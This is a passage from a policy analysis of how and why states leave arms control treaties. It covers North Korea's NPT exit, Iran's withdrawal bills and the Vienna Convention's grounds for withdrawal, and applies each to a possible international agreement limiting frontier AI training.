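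Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) noted that they set no date and announced no arms control talks. The next day, Russia's deputy foreign minister said there were no grounds to expect a formal dialogue with the United States, with or without China, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

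### Cluster munitions and landmines

In March 2025 Lithuania became the first country to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans weapons that scatter many small bombs over a wide area. It had given six months' notice the previous September. Its government argued that Russia, which never joined, was using these weapons in Ukraine and that Lithuania could not do without them.

Five countries soon used the same argument to leave the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, which Russia had not joined either. The defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving in March 2025, and two weeks later Finland's government announced that it planned to leave too. Each country gave six months' notice. The three Baltic states left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. Humanitarian groups and many other members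 protested, but nobody imposed penalties. Norway, which also borders Russia and is also in NATO, decided to stay, so the Russian threat alone did not determine whether a country left.

### Sorting the causes

The table counts the five landmine exits as one episode because the governments gave the same reason and mostly acted together. It lists the two Open Skies exits separately because their causes differed. "Main" marks a cause without which the exit probably would not have happened when it did. These labels are judgements, and the entries for domestic politics are the most open to dispute.

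| Exit | Other side's cheating | Armed non-party | New technology | Changed threat | Domestic politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, ABM Treaty (2002) | – | Main | Partly | Main | Partly |
| Russia, CFE (2007, 2023) | – | Partly | – | Main | – |
| US, Iran deal (2018) | – | – | – | – | Main |
| US, INF (2019) | Main | Main | – | – | Partly |
| US, Open Skies (2020) | Main | – | Partly | – | Partly |
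| Russia, Open Skies (2021) | – | Main | – | – | – |
| Russia, test-ban ratification (2023) | – | Main | – | Partly | – |
| Russia, New START (suspended 2023) | Partly | Partly | – | Main | – |
| Lithuania, cluster munitions (2025) | – | Main | – | Main | – |
| Five states, landmines (2025–26) | – | Main | – | Main | – |
| **Main cause in** | **2** | **6** | **0** | **5** | **1** |

An armed state outside the agreement was a main cause in six of the ten episodes, and a changed threat in five. Cheating was a main cause in only two, although treaty negotiators spend much of their effort trying to catch it. In both of those cases, the accusers' allies agreed with the accusation. If each withdrawal from the landmine treaty counts separately, an armed state outside the agreement was a main cause of ten of the 14 departures.

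The non-party was sometimes a former member, so one state's withdrawal can give another a reason to leave. Russia left Open Skies because the United States, which had already withdrawn, might still receive the pictures taken under the treaty.

### What an AI agreement would face

An AI agreement would be especially vulnerable to a strong state outside it. Finke's (2026) representative reason for leaving, in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, is that a non-member that was far behind gets enough chips to train at the agreement's limit and starts building the facilities. China's nuclear build-up has taken years, in view of American satellites, while the fastest construction of a frontier data centre that Finke cites took about four months. The members would also be making little or no progress while the outsider caught up. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a report on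 how AI developers can back up their claims, adds that agreements are harder to hold together when many actors can get the technology and one defection gives the others a reason to defect.

This danger is easier to reduce for AI than it was for landmines, which almost any country can make. A few companies make the advanced chips, so if their host countries joined, those countries could refuse to supply any state that stayed out. Finke thinks every state able to host frontier development would probably end up signing. Smuggling and chips already sold would weaken that control, and a state outside the treaty might still find better algorithms.

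New technology was not a main cause of any withdrawal in the table, but it could become one for an AI treaty. Tanks and warheads change slowly, so a limit on their number means much the same thing after ten years. A limit on FLOP would restrict AI less over time because algorithms keep improving. Finke also expects states' views of the risks and benefits of AI to shift more quickly than their views in other policy areas, which would give more governments a sincere reason to say that circumstances had changed.

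Domestic pressure to leave an AI treaty would probably be stronger too. Few voters or companies lost money because of the ABM Treaty, but a training limit would hold back a large industry and any growth and medical advances its products might bring. The Paris climate agreement, which also has economic costs, may be a better guide than the nuclear treaties. The United States has left it, rejoined and left again as presidents changed. If a president made an AI agreement without Senate approval, as happened with the Iran deal, the next president could easily abandon it.

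Suspicion of cheating could also do more damage to an AI agreement than it did to earlier treaties. The United States and Russia argued for years over the range of a single missile, which engineers can measure. A government would find it much harder to prove that none of its researchers was working on a forbidden training method. Changes in the threats members face seem likely to affect an AI agreement about as much as they affected earlier ones. A war between members, or one in which they armed opposite sides, could end inspections, as the war in Ukraine ended hopes of restoring them under New START.

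### Do exit clauses cause exits?

Finke recommends a withdrawal clause mainly because a state outside the treaty might catch up. The paper suggests that drafters might leave the clause out if no such state existed. It cites the controversial uses of the clauses in the ABM Treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. The naval treaty is weak support, because after about 14 years any party could end it on two years' notice without giving a reason. Japan gave that notice in 1934, and the treaty expired for everyone at the end of 1936.

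The record since 2001 gives the claim little support either. Four of the ten episodes began without a state using a withdrawal clause. The Iran deal had no such clause. Russia suspended the CFE Treaty and New START, although it could have withdrawn from both, and it passed a law to reverse its ratification of the test-ban treaty. Treaties with nearly identical withdrawal clauses have also fared very differently. The Biological Weapons Convention lets its 189 parties leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events require it, and none has left. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has lost only North Korea, whose exit many other members do not recognise.

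A withdrawal clause may still make leaving easier. Putin could call Bush's decision to leave the ABM Treaty a mistake but not a breach, and the countries that left the landmine treaty could truthfully say they had followed its rules. This effect is hard to measure because almost every modern arms control treaty has such a clause, and some states would not have signed without one.

Ukraine offers a rough test of what happens when a treaty restricts withdrawal. Under the landmine treaty, a country at war cannot complete its withdrawal until the war ends. Ukraine decided to leave in June 2025 anyway, and the next month told the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty, which the text does not provide for. Scher and colleagues want "barriers to withdrawal" in an AI agreement because they fear that one departure would start a race. Barriers might keep a hesitant government in, but a determined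 one could suspend the agreement as Ukraine did, and the other members would lose the notice that an ordinary withdrawal gives them.

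## North Korea's exit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and Iran's threat to follow

North Korea is the only country that has announced its withdrawal from the NPT, and it did so twice. In 1993 it gave notice, negotiated for three months and suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. In 2003 it announced its withdrawal again and claimed that it owed only one more day of notice. It tested a nuclear bomb less than four years later. Members of Iran's parliament now want Iran to leave under the same article of the treaty.

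### What Article X requires

Article X lets a member leave if it judges that "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject matter have put its supreme interests at risk. It must give all the other members and the UN Security Council three months' notice and describe the events in that notice. The ABM Treaty set nearly the same test but required six months' notice.

The departing state judges for itself whether the events are serious enough. The Council receives the notice but does not have to approve it, according to DW's *Will Iran withdraw from nuclear non-proliferation treaty?* (2026). The drafters presumably included the Council so that it could use its general powers over threats to peace before the three-month notice period ended.

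Each member without nuclear weapons must sign a safeguards agreement, which gives the IAEA the right to inspect its nuclear sites. The agreement ends if the state leaves the treaty.

### The first notice

North Korea joined the treaty on 12 December 1985. Its state news agency, KCNA (2003), explained that the Soviet Union had made membership a condition of selling it nuclear power stations. The Soviet project ended with a survey of the land. KCNA presents North Korea's own reactor at Yongbyon as the fallback, but work on that reactor began in 1979, six years before North Korea joined, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*.

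The safeguards agreement was due within 18 months but took effect only in April 1992, nearly five years late. KCNA blamed the delay on American nuclear weapons in South Korea. Once inspections began, the IAEA found that the plutonium North Korea had declared did not match its nuclear waste, which suggested that it had made more than it admitted. Inspectors asked to see two sites that seemed to hold waste. North Korea refused, calling the sites military bases. In February 1993 the IAEA used its power to demand a special inspection for the first time, and on 12 March North Korea gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

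Other governments responded during the three-month notice period. On 1 April the IAEA's board found North Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement and reported it to the Security Council, which called on North Korea to comply. Russia, Britain and the United States, the treaty's official custodians, questioned whether North Korea's reasons were related to the treaty's subject matter. The United States also opened direct talks. On 11 June, the day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, the United States promised not to use or threaten force, and North Korea suspended its withdrawal for "as long as we deemed necessary", in KCNA's words.

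North Korea then claimed a "unique status" between membership and withdrawal, under which it owed only limited inspections. The IAEA insisted that the safeguards agreement still applied in full, but was allowed only limited inspections. In May 1994 North Korea unloaded the Yongbyon reactor's fuel so hastily that inspectors could no longer work out how much plutonium it had made earlier. In October it signed the Agreed Framework with the United States, promising to freeze the reactor and its related plants, stay in the treaty and eventually accept full inspections. In return, according to NTI, an international consortium would finance and supply two modern reactors by 2003. The United States would also arrange 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year until the first reactor was running.

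North Korea had therefore gained a good deal by threatening to leave, but the other side also gained, because IAEA inspectors stayed at Yongbyon and monitored the freeze for eight years.

### One day's notice

In October 2002 the United States announced that North Korean officials had admitted to a secret programme to enrich uranium. North Korea neither confirmed nor denied this at the time, according to the Acronym Institute. The consortium building the reactors stopped the oil deliveries. On 12 December North Korea said it was ending the freeze. Ten days later it began cutting the IAEA's seals and disabling the agency's cameras, and on 27 December it ordered the inspectors out.

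North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty on 10 January 2003. RFE/RL (2003) reported that day that the withdrawal had "immediate effect", and North Korea dated it to 11 January. It argued that it did not need to restart the notice period because it had already served all but one day of it in 1993.

The IAEA's board referred the matter to the Security Council on 12 February. The Council discussed it on 9 April, expressed "concern", and took no further action on the withdrawal that spring.

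### Whether North Korea has left

The members have never settled whether this withdrawal was valid. The answer depends largely on what happened to the 1993 notice.

| View of the two announcements | Date of exit |
|---|---|
| North Korea paused the 1993 notice and finished it in 2003 | 11 January 2003 |
| North Korea cancelled the 1993 notice, so the 2003 announcement began a new one | 10 April 2003 |
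| Neither announcement met the terms of Article X | None: North Korea is still a member |

North Korea's view that it could pause its withdrawal notice and resume it later is weak. Article X does not provide for pausing a notice, and the general law of treaties lets a state revoke one but does not mention suspending it. If pausing were allowed, any member could give notice, stop after 89 days, and keep the right to leave overnight for as long as it liked. The other members would then have no warning when it left. An AI treaty would have the same loophole unless its drafters ruled out pausing.

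According to NTI, most observers hold the second view. *Iran Threatens to Withdraw from the NPT* (Flatoff 2026) calls the exit illegal because North Korea did not give proper notice, but still counts it as a withdrawal. The third view has some support in the treaty's wording. North Korea's complaints in 1993 were about a military exercise and an inspection, and it is debatable whether an inspection that the treaty system allows can be an extraordinary event.

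No one is responsible for deciding whether North Korea is still a member of the treaty. The IAEA is not a party to the treaty, so it cannot rule on who belongs to it. Neither the members, the three custodians nor the Security Council has issued an agreed statement on North Korea's status. The usual count of 191 members includes North Korea. Resolution 1718, which the Council adopted after North Korea's 2006 nuclear test, was ambiguous because it demanded both that North Korea retract its announcement of withdrawal and that it return to the treaty.

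This ambiguity lets governments that never accepted the exit keep saying that North Korea is breaking its obligations, but it has not forced North Korea to accept inspections. According to the IAEA, its inspectors returned to Yongbyon in July 2007, after North Korea agreed to this in talks with five other countries, and left in April 2009, when North Korea ended all cooperation.

### Why the notice period did not help in 2003

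North Korea ordered the inspectors out two weeks before it announced its withdrawal. It also had about 8,000 used fuel rods, unloaded in 1994 and stored under IAEA seal, which held enough plutonium for perhaps half a dozen bombs. Later in 2003 it said it had finished extracting the plutonium. North Korea had therefore done most of the slow work before the notice period began, while it was still a member of the treaty.

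Other governments also had few good options. North Korean artillery could hit Seoul, and American intelligence thought the country might already have one or two bombs. China opposed strong action by the Security Council. The United States was invading Iraq, and its troops took Baghdad on the day the Council expressed its concern. The treaty also gave its members no agreed procedure to follow, such as an emergency meeting.

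A longer notice period would probably have made little difference. In 1993 three months had been enough to reach a deal, because the inspectors were still in the country, the fuel was still in the reactor, and the United States was willing to offer something.

### What the exit brought and what it cost

North Korea tested its first nuclear device on 9 October 2006 and carried out five more tests by 2017. In 2025 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that the country had about 50 warheads. The programme seems unlikely to have grown so large under full inspections, although the secret enrichment work suggests that North Korea might have continued on a smaller scale inside the treaty.

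The Council adopted Resolution 1718 three years and nine months after the withdrawal, in response to North Korea's first nuclear test five days earlier. The resolution banned trade with North Korea in heavy weapons, nuclear and missile technology, and luxury goods. Much harsher sanctions followed in 2016 and 2017, including bans on exports of coal, iron, seafood and textiles. South Korea's central bank estimated that the North's economy shrank by 3.5% in 2017 and 4.1% in 2018. North Korea also lost the two promised reactors, which the consortium never finished.

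These are heavy costs for a poor country, but they have not made its government give up the weapons. Enforcement has also weakened. In 2024 Russia, which was buying North Korean shells for its war in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the sanctions. A government considering withdrawal today could reasonably conclude that leaving itself brings little punishment, and that the serious penalties come after a test, when the state already has a bomb.

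### Proposals to make leaving harder

Several governments tried to close the gap at the treaty's 2005 review conference, which members hold every five years. The European Union proposed that any notice of withdrawal lead to immediate consultations, that a departing state remain answerable for earlier violations, and that nuclear equipment it had acquired for peaceful purposes stay under inspection. Canada wanted members to be able to hold an emergency meeting when a state gave notice. A UN panel on global threats had already recommended immediately checking whether a state that gave notice had kept to the treaty.

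None of these ideas became a rule. The conference spent more than half of its four weeks arguing over its agenda and procedure, and ended without any substantive agreement. Many non-aligned countries also regarded withdrawal as a sovereign right that a conference could not restrict. They had a point, because a formal amendment needs the approval of a majority of the members, including all five recognised nuclear powers, and binds only the states that ratify it. The 2010 conference discussed the ideas again but didn't adopt them as rules, and Article X still has its original wording.

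The Security Council went further in Resolution 1887, which it adopted unanimously in September 2009. It promised to address any notice of withdrawal "without delay", but this commits it only to discuss the matter, and any of the five permanent members could still veto a response. No state has given notice since, so the promise is untested. The resolution also affirmed that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before leaving, as general treaty law already suggested.

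In the same resolution the Council encouraged, but did not require, countries that export nuclear technology to reserve a right to take it back. If the buyer ended or broke its safeguards agreement, the seller could demand the return of the material and equipment, along with any plutonium made with them. The United States already had a similar right because its law requires one in its nuclear cooperation agreements.

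Even a universal right of return would have done little about North Korea, which designed its Yongbyon reactor to use domestic uranium and graphite to avoid depending on foreign suppliers. It would also do little about Iran's enrichment, since Iran makes its own centrifuges. Enforcing the right also depends on the departing government letting someone remove a reactor. The idea may suit AI better, because very few countries can make their own advanced chips.

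### Iran's withdrawal bills

Iranian politicians have threatened to leave the treaty many times. In June 2025, during the Israeli bombing, the foreign ministry said parliament was preparing a bill to leave (Reuters, *Iran foreign ministry says parliament is preparing bill to leave NPT*, 2025). Members of parliament raised the idea again that September, when UN sanctions returned. After the United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026, the lawmaker Malek Shariati introduced a bill to take Iran out of the treaty and repeal the law implementing the 2015 nuclear deal. Flatoff notes that parliament was not even meeting in person at the time.

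The latest push for withdrawal began on 20 September 2026, when another lawmaker, Hossein Ali Haji Deligani, sent parliament's presiding board a withdrawal proposal marked with the highest urgency. He argued that after two rounds of attacks, membership brought Iran only harm. Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, a member of the national security committee, replied that Iran would not leave, citing instructions from higher officials. According to the Egyptian newspaper Veto (2026), Bakhshayesh Ardestani thought Iran should withdraw only once it had a nuclear weapon, because merely announcing or debating the move could bring further harm.

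On 29 September a deputy speaker, Ali Nikzad, said that parliament was studying a bill and its international consequences. The Azerbaijani outlet Zerkalo (2026) reported that lawmakers would debate it on the day it reached the floor. Press TV's *Iran's NPT exit debate* (2026) reported that by mid-November the calls to reconsider membership had spread to the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses Iran's Supreme Leader. Press TV is a state broadcaster, so its coverage may be part of the pressure.

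On 23 November Ebrahim Azizi, the chair of the national security committee, said that the bills were registered and that parliament had the will to pass them urgently, but it was waiting for a decision by the state's leadership, the Azerbaijani site Haqqin (2026) reported. The foreign ministry said the same day that the treaty applied to Iran for as long as it was a member, according to the Israeli site NEWSru (2026). Parliament had not voted. If it passes a bill, the Guardian Council, a body of clerics and jurists, can still veto it, and a withdrawal would also need the Supreme Leader's approval. Iran would then have to give three months' notice.

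Threatening to leave the treaty may serve Iran better than leaving it. Behrooz Bayat, a former IAEA consultant, told DW that other governments would almost certainly see withdrawal as a step towards building a bomb or keeping that option open, which could raise the risk of further attacks. The three-month notice period would give Israel and the United States time to act, and both have already bombed Iran while it was a member. Shahin Modarres, a security analyst, argued that Iran can keep others uncertain about its intentions by staying in the treaty while restricting inspectors, and that a formal exit would end that uncertainty.

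China Daily reported in March that some Iranian supporters of withdrawal say they want to stop inspectors from spying, not to build a weapon. That reason is less convincing now that inspectors no longer have much access. A law enacted in July 2025 suspended Iran's cooperation with the IAEA.

Leaving would therefore change the IAEA's legal position more than its daily work. Today the agency can demand to see Iran's enriched uranium and the Isfahan plant, and its board can report a refusal as a breach. Once Iran's withdrawal notice expired, its safeguards agreement would lapse and the IAEA would lose its general right to inspect. Other governments could still hold Iran responsible for what it did as a member. They could also dispute the exit, as some dispute North Korea's, but inspectors could return only if Iran consented or was willing to obey a Security Council decision requiring it.

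## Checking whether a departure is lawful

Iran could leave the NPT by following Article X. An AI agreement might have no such article, or a party might not want to wait out the notice period. The party's legal advisers would then look for another lawful way out in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which contains the general rules on how states make, keep and end treaties. Diplomats adopted it in 1969, and Britain's foreign ministry, the FCDO (1980), published the full text when the convention came into force.

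China has joined the convention. The United States signed it but never ratified it, so only the parts that count as customary law bind the country. Customary law is the set of rules that states follow because they believe the law requires it. According to the International Court of Justice, the UN court for disputes between states, customary law includes much of the articles on breach, impossibility and changed circumstances (*Case Concerning the Gabcíkovo-Nagymaros Project*, 1997).

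### Whether the agreement is a treaty

An adviser would first check whether the agreement is a treaty. Article 2 of the Vienna Convention covers written agreements between states that are "governed by international law", whatever their title. An exchange of letters can therefore be a treaty, and a document signed at a summit may be only a political promise. The Iran nuclear deal was a political promise, and the AI understandings that Trump and Xi announced in 2026 appear to be the same. A government that drops such a deal may anger its partners, but it owes them no notice, reasons or compensation, and they can stop complying just as easily.

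In December 1960, Britain held up a fishing deal with Iceland to make sure it would be binding. Iceland's draft was not framed as a binding agreement, according to the International Court of Justice (1973). Britain wanted a text "expressly stated to constitute an Agreement". It also wanted the text registered with the UN, because states cannot rely on an unregistered treaty before UN bodies. Iceland accepted both demands, and eleven years later Britain was able to take Iceland to court.

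A binding agreement can still fail. Finke expects reputation to be the main reason great powers stay in an AI agreement, unless the parties can switch off one another's chips. Leaving probably damages a state's reputation more if the agreement is binding, since other governments can then call the departure illegal as well as unwelcome.

### Leaving with or without a withdrawal clause

Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention, a state can leave a treaty by following the treaty's own terms, or at any time if all the other parties consent. If the treaty has a withdrawal clause, the adviser checks whether the state has met the clause's terms, including those on grounds and notice.

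If the treaty has no withdrawal clause, Article 56 bars a state from leaving unless it can show that the parties meant to allow withdrawal or that the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. The state must then give at least 12 months' notice.

Hungary failed to show that it had a right to withdraw from its 1977 treaty with Czechoslovakia, which had no withdrawal clause. The two countries had agreed to build two linked sets of locks and hydroelectric plants on the Danube. The International Court of Justice found no sign that they had meant to allow withdrawal, and the long-term joint investment suggested the opposite. Hungary could therefore end the treaty only on one of the limited grounds in the Vienna Convention.

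A court would probably reach the same conclusion about an AI treaty without a withdrawal clause. Almost every modern arms control treaty has one, so the omission would look deliberate. The departing state could reply that a treaty about national security must, by its nature, let a state protect itself, but that would be hard to argue when the negotiators knew how to write a withdrawal clause and chose not to.

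### When another party breaks the treaty

Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state respond to a material breach, which is either a repudiation of the treaty that the convention does not allow or a violation of a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. A secret training run far above the limit would clearly qualify, and a late report probably would not. Refusing inspectors access to one data centre would be harder to classify, but it would probably qualify if the treaty depended on inspection.

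If the United States and China were the only parties, either could respond to a material breach by ending the treaty or suspending some or all of it. With more parties, the others can end the treaty only if they all agree, either for everyone or only between themselves and the violator. A party specially affected by the breach can suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. Any party can suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes the position of all the others. Breaching a training limit seems to fit this description well, because each government accepts the limit on the understanding that its rivals will too. But this rule allows only suspension, so a state using it would remain a party.

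A state can also respond to a breach too early. Hungary stopped work on the Danube project in 1989 after strong public criticism. In November 1991 Czechoslovakia began building a smaller scheme that would divert the river on its own territory, and on 19 May 1992 Hungary announced that it was ending the treaty. The International Court of Justice ruled that this was too early, because building the works was lawful and Czechoslovakia broke the treaty only when it diverted the river that October. Hungary had also weakened its case by breaking the treaty first. The Court held that the treaty survived even though both sides had broken it.

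A state might similarly leave an AI treaty because a rival was building enormous data centres. If the treaty forbade only training above the limit, the rival would not have broken it yet. Once the data centres were finished, the forbidden training run might take only hours. Other parties could rely on Article 60 in time only if the treaty also forbade such preparations.

Breaches of other agreements do not count under Article 60. If one party to an AI treaty violated a trade agreement with another party, the injured state could take countermeasures, which are normally unlawful steps that are allowed in response to a wrong. Countermeasures must be proportionate. The Court ruled that Czechoslovakia's diversion was disproportionate because it took 80 to 90% of the river's water.

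### Impossibility and necessity

Article 61 lets a state leave if something indispensable for carrying out the treaty has permanently disappeared or been destroyed. The states that negotiated the convention considered including serious financial difficulties as a ground and decided against it. A state also cannot rely on impossibility caused by its own breach.

Impossibility of performance would rarely help a state leave an AI agreement, because a state can almost always refrain from training a model. If a war destroyed the monitored data centres, the duty to admit inspectors to them might become impossible, but the duty not to train above the limit would remain. If the data centres could be rebuilt, the state could suspend the duties it was unable to carry out, but not end them.

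A government might also claim that an emergency forced it to break the limit. Hungary made a similar argument, and the Court held that necessity can excuse a state for failing to perform a treaty but cannot end the treaty. The duty to comply returns when the emergency is over.

### Fundamental change of circumstances

Article 62 is the ground that a state leaving an AI treaty would be most likely to try, since so much about AI changes quickly. Its wording is negative, and a state may not rely on a change unless it meets all of these conditions:

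1. The change is fundamental, compared with the circumstances when the parties made the treaty.
2. The parties did not foresee it.
3. The earlier circumstances were an essential basis of the parties' consent.
4. The change radically transforms the extent of the obligations that the state still has to perform.

Even then, a state cannot use Article 62 to leave a treaty that sets a boundary, and it cannot rely on a change that results from its own breach of the treaty or of any other international obligation it owes to another party. If a member of an AI treaty secretly supplied chips to an outsider in breach of the treaty, it could not then cite the resulting danger from that outsider as grounds for leaving. A state that meets the conditions may suspend the treaty instead of leaving it.

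The leading cases show how hard the conditions are to meet. In a 1961 agreement, Britain accepted Iceland's exclusive 12-mile fishing zone, and either country could take a dispute over any later extension to the International Court of Justice. Iceland then moved to extend the zone to 50 miles and refused to take part in the resulting case (*Fisheries Jurisdiction Case*, 1973). It argued that the agreement no longer applied because modern fishing fleets threatened the fish stocks it depended on.

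The International Court of Justice accepted that changed circumstances could end a treaty, and cited the traditional view that a change is fundamental if it endangers a party's existence or vital development. But the Court was deciding only whether it could hear the case, and better trawlers had not changed Iceland's duty to let it do so. A change qualifies only if it increases the burden of a party's obligations until performance is "something essentially different from that originally undertaken". The Court also held that Iceland could not repudiate its part of the agreement merely because some of its reasons for signing had weakened or disappeared.

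In the Danube case, Hungary listed several changes since 1977, and the International Court of Justice rejected all of them. The change in Hungary's political and economic system was not closely enough linked to a treaty about energy, floods and shipping. The project looked less profitable, but the fall in expected profits was not large enough to transform the obligations. Advances in environmental science and law were not "completely unforeseen", and the treaty had articles that let the parties adapt the project to them.

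The plea succeeded in the European Court of Justice's *Racke v Hauptzollamt Mainz* (1998). In 1980 the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union, and its member states signed a cooperation agreement with Yugoslavia that reduced customs duties on goods including wine. When war broke out in Yugoslavia in 1991, the Community suspended the concessions at once, although the agreement could be ended on six months' notice. Racke, a German wine importer, challenged the higher duty it had to pay as a result. The court held that peace in Yugoslavia, with institutions able to carry out the agreement, had been an essential basis of consent. It said that performance did not have to be impossible for the plea to succeed, and that there was no point in encouraging trade with a country that was breaking up.

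*Racke* is a weaker precedent than it looks because the European Court of Justice asked only whether the Community had made an obvious error. The court did not examine whether the parties had foreseen the change, and the German court that referred the case doubted that the war had transformed the obligations of an economic agreement. A departing government would face a harder task if it had to prove all the conditions against another state.

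### Four changes that might affect an AI treaty

The table applies the two hardest conditions to a treaty with a training limit like the one in the MIRI draft. The answers are judgements, since no court has decided such a case.

| Change | Did the parties foresee it? | Does it transform the obligations? | Would the plea succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A non-party nears the frontier | Probably | Arguably, because restraint becomes much more dangerous | Probably not, but it is the strongest of the four |
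| Better algorithms make the limit meaningless | Yes | No, the limit restrains states less | No |
| Researchers show that alignment is solved | Yes, as a reason to end the treaty | Probably not | Probably not |
| One party's AI industry collapses | Perhaps not | No, restraint becomes easier | No |

Finke sees a likely case for Article 62 when a non-party has a realistic chance of overtaking the members. A state could easily argue that the absence of such a rival was an essential basis of consent. Its duty not to train would be the same, but obeying it while an outsider overtook every member could endanger the state's security in a way no member accepted when it signed. That is close to the traditional view the Court cited in 1973.

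The difficulty is that negotiators can foresee a threat from countries that refuse to join. The MIRI Technical Governance Team has explained that, under its draft, members would deny such countries chips, ban imports of their AI services and, if necessary, sabotage their projects. Negotiators who had included these measures could hardly claim that they had not thought about non-parties. A departing state would have to argue that they foresaw only a weak outsider, not one that could defeat all these measures.

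Algorithmic progress is a poor ground because it makes a fixed FLOP limit less burdensome. A member might reasonably complain that the treaty no longer protected it, but its own obligations would not have become harder to meet. The MIRI draft also weakens this ground by letting the technical body lower the limits immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change would apply for 30 days unless the Executive Council objected. The Danube treaty's articles on adapting the project weakened Hungary's argument in much the same way.

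If researchers showed how to make superintelligence reliably do what people intend, many governments would feel that the treaty had lost its purpose. They would have a better argument than Iceland did, because the Court's ruling on lost motives concerned parts of an agreement whose purpose had not changed. *Racke* also supports them, since the European judges saw no point in continuing concessions that could no longer achieve their aim. But members might also have wanted to prevent misuse, an arms race or mass unemployment, and solving alignment would not remove those dangers. Finke notes that Scher and colleagues name a consensus that alignment methods work as one condition for ending their agreement. Under such a condition, members that disagreed about whether the problem was solved would be arguing about how to apply the treaty, not about a change it had failed to cover.

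A country whose AI industry collapsed would find it easier not to train frontier systems. It might struggle to pay for inspections, but the negotiators of the Vienna Convention refused to treat financial trouble as impossibility. Under the Danube judgment, disappointing returns are not enough for Article 62 either. If the industry collapsed because of sanctions for the country's own cheating, the country would probably also be barred from relying on its own breach.

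### Is AI progress too foreseeable?

A more general argument against using Article 62 is that governments would sign an AI treaty because they expected rapid progress, so no advance in AI could be a change they had failed to foresee. The Danube case supports this argument. The Court found it enough that developments in environmental science between 1977 and 1992 were not completely unforeseen and that the treaty allowed for them. Hungary and Czechoslovakia did not need to have predicted particular discoveries.

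Expecting progress in general is different from foreseeing a particular change. Article 62 excludes changes that the parties foresaw, but its wording does not exclude every change they could have foreseen. Suppose the negotiators expected the compute needed for a given capability to keep falling at its historical rate. If a single invention then cut it a thousandfold in a month, a government could fairly say that nobody had foreseen this, even though everyone had expected better algorithms.

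The reply is right about the wording, but it would make few departures lawful. A court would look at what the negotiators had discussed and what powers they had given the technical body. If that body could lower the limit by any amount, the treaty's arrangements might cover even a thousandfold improvement. The departing state would also have to show that the change had transformed its obligations, and a surprising change can fail that test as easily as an expected one. Article 62 is therefore most likely to help a state when a sudden advance by an outsider defeats the treaty's safeguards and puts the members in serious danger.

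### Notice, objections and surviving duties

A state that relies on breach, impossibility or changed circumstances must follow Article 65. It notifies the other parties in writing of what it intends to do and why. Except in cases of special urgency, it then waits at least three months. If no party objects, it can go ahead by sending them a formal document. The other parties may ask for proof of the sender's authority unless the head of state, head of government or foreign minister has signed the document.

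If another party objects, the parties must look for a peaceful solution. If they haven't found one after 12 months, any of them can start conciliation through the UN Secretary-General, but the conciliators' recommendations are not binding. The wording implies that the withdrawing state should remain in the treaty in the meantime, but a government that ignored the objection could build a data centre and train a frontier system before the conciliators met.

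Courts have disagreed about how far this procedure binds states outside the convention. In 1997 the International Court of Justice noted both parties' agreement that it generally reflects customary law and contains principles based on good faith. The European Court of Justice held the next year that its specific requirements are not customary law. The United States could cite the European ruling to avoid the three-month wait. In the fisheries case, Britain argued that changed circumstances never allow a state to end a treaty on its own authority, only to ask for termination and submit any dispute to an independent body. The International Court of Justice did not have to decide the point, because the 1961 agreement already referred such disputes to it.

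Once a withdrawal takes effect, Article 70 releases the state from further performance unless the treaty provides otherwise. The state keeps any obligations that arose from carrying out the treaty before then, so it is still responsible for earlier cheating. The MIRI Technical Governance Team's draft would also require a departing state to spend the 12 months before it left helping to neutralise its large chip clusters, and the other parties could still act against it afterwards if it raced to build superintelligence.

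An invalid withdrawal leaves the treaty in force, so a state that stops complying is in breach. After the Danube judgment, Hungary owed compensation for abandoning the works, Slovakia owed compensation for diverting the river, and both had to negotiate how to carry out the treaty.

### Whether a US president can leave alone

A withdrawal that is lawful under international law can still violate the withdrawing country's constitution. The US Constitution requires two thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty but does not specify who can end one. After President Jimmy Carter recognised the government in Beijing in 1978 and gave notice ending the defence treaty with Taiwan, Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress challenged the decision in court. Goldwater's *Speech on the Termination of the Sino-American Mutual Defense Treaty* (1977), reprinted by Teaching American History, had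 argued that the Constitution requires the Senate or Congress to have a role in ending any treaty.

In *Goldwater v. Carter*, the trial court issued an injunction, holding that historical practice required the Senate to take part in ending the treaty, according to Gillman, Graber and Whittington. An appeals court ruled for Carter. In December 1979 the U.S. Supreme Court threw out that judgment without hearing oral argument and ordered the trial court to dismiss the case. Four justices thought the dispute was political and that the president and Congress should settle it. Justice Lewis Powell disagreed, but considered the case premature because Congress had not formally opposed Carter. Justice Thurgood Marshall joined the result without giving reasons. Two other justices wanted a full hearing.

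Only Justice William Brennan would have ruled for Carter, on the ground that a president alone decides which foreign governments to recognise. That reasoning would not cover an AI treaty with China, because leaving it would have nothing to do with recognition. The Supreme Court never decided whether a president acting alone can withdraw from a treaty. In practice presidents have done so, including when the United States left the ABM, INF and Open Skies treaties.

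Powell's opinion suggests that Congress could get a different result by passing a law that requires its approval before a president leaves an AI treaty. A president who ignored the law would create the direct conflict that was missing in 1979. Congress passed a law of this kind for NATO in December 2023. Courts might still decline to intervene, as the four justices wanted to.

Other governments could make little use of the objection. Under the Vienna Convention, they can accept a notice signed by a head of state without asking for further proof of authority. Even a state trying to escape a treaty it joined in breach of its own law must show, under Article 46, that the violation was obvious to any other state acting in good faith. American lawyers have argued for decades about the president's power to withdraw from treaties, so China could hardly claim that a president's notice was obviously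 invalid.

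## Writing the withdrawal clause

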